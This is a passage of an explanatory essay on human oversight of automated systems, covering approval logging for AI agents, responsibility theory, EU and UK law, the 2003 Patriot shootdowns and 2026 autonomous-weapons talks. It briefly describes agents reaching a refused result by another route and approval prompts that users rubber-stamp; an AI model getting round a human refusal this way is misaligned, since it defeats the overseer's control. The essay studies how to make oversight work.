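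People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The trial covered a single session with a chat assistant, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who supervises agents for a year. It also measured how well people learned a new skill, and an experienced programmer may lose an old one more slowly or not at all.

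Evidence about existing skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

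Some users notice the risk themselves. One man in the study by Beacock and colleagues had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb". When people review an agent's work, a practical safeguard is to have them regularly do some of it by hand, which also lets their employer check whether they still can.

### What a designer could log

Approval rates are a poor measure of oversight, so a designer could occasionally test users with planted dangerous commands that never run, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. If the designer also records how often each user refuses harmless commands, the designer can calculate d′ from the same people instead of combining data from testers and ordinary users.

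One person won't see enough planted commands for a company to measure their refusal rate precisely. If a user refuses three out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 38 per cent, so the company would have to combine results across a team. Users should know that such tests happen, because telling them is fair and gives them a reason to keep reading the commands.

The planted commands must also be clearly dangerous, because a refusal can't count as right or wrong if reasonable reviewers would disagree about the command. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. In the cautious role, it labeled 45 of them safe, and in the pragmatic role, 87.

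Each refusal should come with a short reason, so that the designer can tell refusals due to danger from those due to a clumsy approach. The log should also record whether the agent later reached the same result in another way, because the refusal would then have changed little.

Recording how long users take to answer, and whether they open the details, would help distinguish people who don't read from people who read but can't judge. If a user answers half a second after a 20-line script appears, the answer is almost certainly routine. A slow answer proves less, because the user may have been doing something else.

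When software recommends a verdict, the designer can sometimes have the person give their own judgement before seeing it. Comparing the two answers shows how often the person adds something the software missed. Recording whether the person was right each time they overruled the software matters as much as counting the overrules, because overruling at random also raises the ResQu score.

For agents that run without approval prompts, user interruptions are the closest equivalent to refusals. A useful log would record what the agent was doing at each interruption, how long the problem had been visible, and how much of the damage the user could still undo.

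## Responsibility and legal tests of human control

A log of refusals and interruptions can show how much a person changed an outcome, but not whether that person should be held responsible for any harm, or whether an organisation has met a legal duty to keep a human in control. Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that responsibility requires, and legislators have written their own tests into laws on automated decisions.

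### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and scholars endorsed it before anyone had defined it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that engineers could design for. They point out that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may lack the information or options to influence what happens. Their definition has two conditions, and a system must meet both.

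Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so it would behave differently if either were different. A program that sorted photos of wolves and huskies failed to do this. It gave correct answers only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It was tracking the snow instead of the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

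Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designed, deployed or used it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The person does not have to be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

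A driver who stamps on the brake wants to stop as fast as possible. Brake assist tracks that reason if it boosts braking when, and only when, the driver has it. But it measures only the pedal, so it can fail the same way as the wolf program. It may boost a brisk press at a traffic light and miss a timid one in an emergency. It tracks a change of mind much better, because lifting the foot ends the extra braking.

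The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, so it can be met even if the driver does not know that brake assist exists. The engineer who set the threshold understands the system and can expect to be questioned if it causes crashes. The driver also meets part of the condition by knowing that a hard press on the brake will stop the car suddenly and that the driver behind may have to react.

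If a user asks an AI agent to "force-push this branch" and it does exactly that, its command tracks the user's reasons well. The user's click on "approve" tracks those reasons only if the user would have refused a command they had good reason to refuse. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, so their clicks barely tracked their reasons.

The tracing condition is also harder to meet with the agent. A user who can't read shell scripts may know that colleagues will blame them if a script deletes the database, but not that this one will. An engineer at the company that made the agent may know how often it makes such mistakes, but assume that users check each command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.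 Nobody meets both parts of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

### Whose reasons, and how closely?

Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count as relevant. An Airbus that prevents its pilot from exceeding 2.5 g tracks the reasons of its designers and regulators rather than the pilot's. If any human's reasons count, a machine could constantly override its user and still qualify as under human control.

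Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answer varies with the setting. They expect a self-driving car to follow society's traffic rules but not one driver's private interpretation of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, develop this idea for cars that switch between human and automated driving. They order reasons by how closely they bear on the car's behaviour, from an immediate intention, such as turning, to longer-term plans and social norms. This ordering helps a designer list the reasons that might matter, but the designer still has to decide which should take priority when they conflict.

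"Relevant" reasons can also be either the reasons people actually have or the ones they ought to have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They argue that control is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. That seems right, since the commander is guilty because of that control. But it means that a designer can't cite tracking alone as evidence that a system is ethical.

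The tracing condition requires less than full understanding of a system, so an AI agent could meet it even though nobody fully understands large language models. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and needs to know what the aircraft can do and where it may fail, not how every part works. Someone could meet a similar standard for an agent by limiting it to a test folder with a backup, where the worst outcome is easy to predict. The condition is much harder to meet if the same agent has access to a company's production database, even if a person approves every command.

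The account also gives no figure for how reliably a system must respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for a reasonable threshold for each purpose, with higher standards in sensitive settings such as healthcare. Testers could at least plant dangerous commands to measure how often a user's click reflects the danger, but someone would still have to decide what rate is good enough.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

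People often assign blame without asking who understood or controlled the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

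Two months later, the investigators' preliminary report described other failures. Uber's software had not correctly identified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Elish also questions whether Uber should have relied on a person to watch for hours and then react within seconds, which people are known to do badly.

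Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The final investigation named her distraction by her phone as the immediate cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one, so she was not simply a scapegoat. She could have braked, which gave her more control than someone who approves an unreadable script. The case supports a narrower version of Elish's point, that an operator's real mistake can draw attention away from the people who chose the design and gave the operator that job.

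Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses when technicians quickly entered certain commands, while its display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and newspapers reported a computer error. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the machine. The technicians also had no way to see the error, but anyone watching the Uber video could see the driver look down.

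A confirmation step can be designed to give a person responsibility as well as control. Elish cites a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers "sign off" on a lane change by using the indicator. The signal gives the car information it may lack if the driver has checked the road, but otherwise it only records that the driver agreed. A click on an approval prompt can likewise record only that the user agreed, particularly once approval fatigue has set in.

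### What three laws require

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants, and an employee makes the final decision on each loan. The EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the UK's newer data law each apply a different test to the employee's role.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside that category. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

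- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for faults
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such output too much
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The bank must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that delayed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), six days before Article 14 would have begun to apply to systems like the bank's. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

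Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer can do, so an employee who could override the score but never does might still satisfy much of it. The main exception covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

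Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. Under European regulators' guidance, token human review does not exempt a decision from the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

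In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

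This test is based on what determined the outcome rather than who signed the decision, much like Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility. It also places duties on the company that understands the score. Otherwise, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan. But the court set no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, isn't conclusive on its own.

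In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated assessment of personal characteristics). The Act doesn't specify what the human must know or how long they must spend, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

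The consequences are also milder than in the EU. A British organisation has more freedom to automate significant decisions, except where sensitive information such as health data is involved. It must tell people about these automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

| Law | What the person must know | What they must be able to do | What they must actually do |
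|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, the meaning of its output and the risk of over-reliance | Override the output and stop the system | Little in each case, except verify biometric matches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The relevant data, under regulators' guidance | Change the decision | Have real influence on the result |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision |

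The GDPR and UK entries describe what keeps a decision from counting as solely automated. Neither law requires a human in every decision.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect. They rely too much on bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the difference.

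His more serious charge is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the official misses an error, the official takes the blame, and the agency avoids the question of whether it should have used the algorithm.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program's score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though the company kept the program's workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. But judges who can't see how a score was calculated may not know when to depart from it.

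Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

The best reply is that weak oversight is a reason to test the human's role rather than give it up. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income has just changed, and a person affected by a decision needs someone with the power to correct it. The SCHUFA judgment also shows that a rubber stamp need not count as human oversight in law, which removes much of the legitimacy that Green worries it provides. Green's own proposal allows human oversight that is supported by evidence.

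This reply works better for the GDPR than for Article 14. A bank could satisfy most of Article 14 with training and an override button, without showing that anyone uses the button well. Even the SCHUFA test was applied only after a woman had been refused a loan and gone to court. Evidence gathered beforehand, such as by planting known errors among real cases, would answer more of Green's criticism than either law does.

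### Weapons that wait for the right moment

Weapons are the hardest test of these ideas because nobody can undo a mistaken shot. Some rifle sights, such as the Israeli-made SMASH, combine a human trigger with automatic timing. The soldier selects a target and holds the trigger, and the weapon fires only when the sight calculates that a hit is likely. If the soldier lets go first, the weapon doesn't fire.

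The soldier still chooses the target and, as with other held controls, can call off the shot until the last moment by releasing the trigger. The sight tracks the soldier's wish to hit that target, and may prevent stray shots. It doesn't assess whether the target is a fighter or a civilian, so that judgement remains entirely with the soldier. The delay also gives the soldier a new duty to notice if the person in the sight raises their hands while the weapon is waiting, and to release the trigger.

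Air defence leaves much less time for judgement. The American Patriot system needs an operator to approve a launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. The army designed it for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew might have only seconds for each target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed, and that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognise general threats but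 not to spot false alarms, and they lacked the usual links to their headquarters.

On 2 April, Patriot units detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that one battery had its launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. An officer ordered the battery to bring them to readiness, meaning to prepare for an attack. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order triggered an immediate launch that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

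A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. This is only an illustration, since not every flight passed near a battery, but it shows how a rare error can matter when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

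The Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. An approval button would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down made an explicit decision to fire and needed better information about what they were looking at.

### The American standard

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Commanders can exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to use a weapon.

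The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, a description that fits the rifle sight. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden, large-scale attacks. Exempt systems must still meet requirements for testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand.

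A central dispute is whether human judgement before deployment is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some scholars want a human decision close in time to each attack, while another argues that proper targeting procedures can be enough. They themselves agree that control doesn't always require a last-minute decision, but they doubt that a procedure helps if commanders don't understand the weapon. A commander would have to consider its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the risk of enemy interference and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

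Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo set deadlines for that work, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could select military targets faster than people can verify them, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

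### The UN talks in 2026

On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on possible elements of an international instrument. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this description leaves key questions open. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find and attack a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may be hard to say in advance what belongs to the system.

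The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it could cover a Patriot battery with an automatic mode even while its crew approves every launch. It probably excludes the rifle sight, since the soldier selects the target. The quoted wording doesn't specify how much a person must understand or do for their action to count as an intervention.

States had already struggled with that problem. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes debates over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the weapons convention failed to agree even to negotiate a treaty. They decided instead to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding, and an expert group will report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

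The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that in the final hours Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold supports a treaty and blames both countries for the outcome. Stanciuc reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules.

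The draft discussed in March included the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. That principle would stop a government from blaming the software, but it doesn't determine which person should be held responsible. Without a rule that also covers designers and commanders, the operator who had a minute to decide would still be the easiest person to blame.
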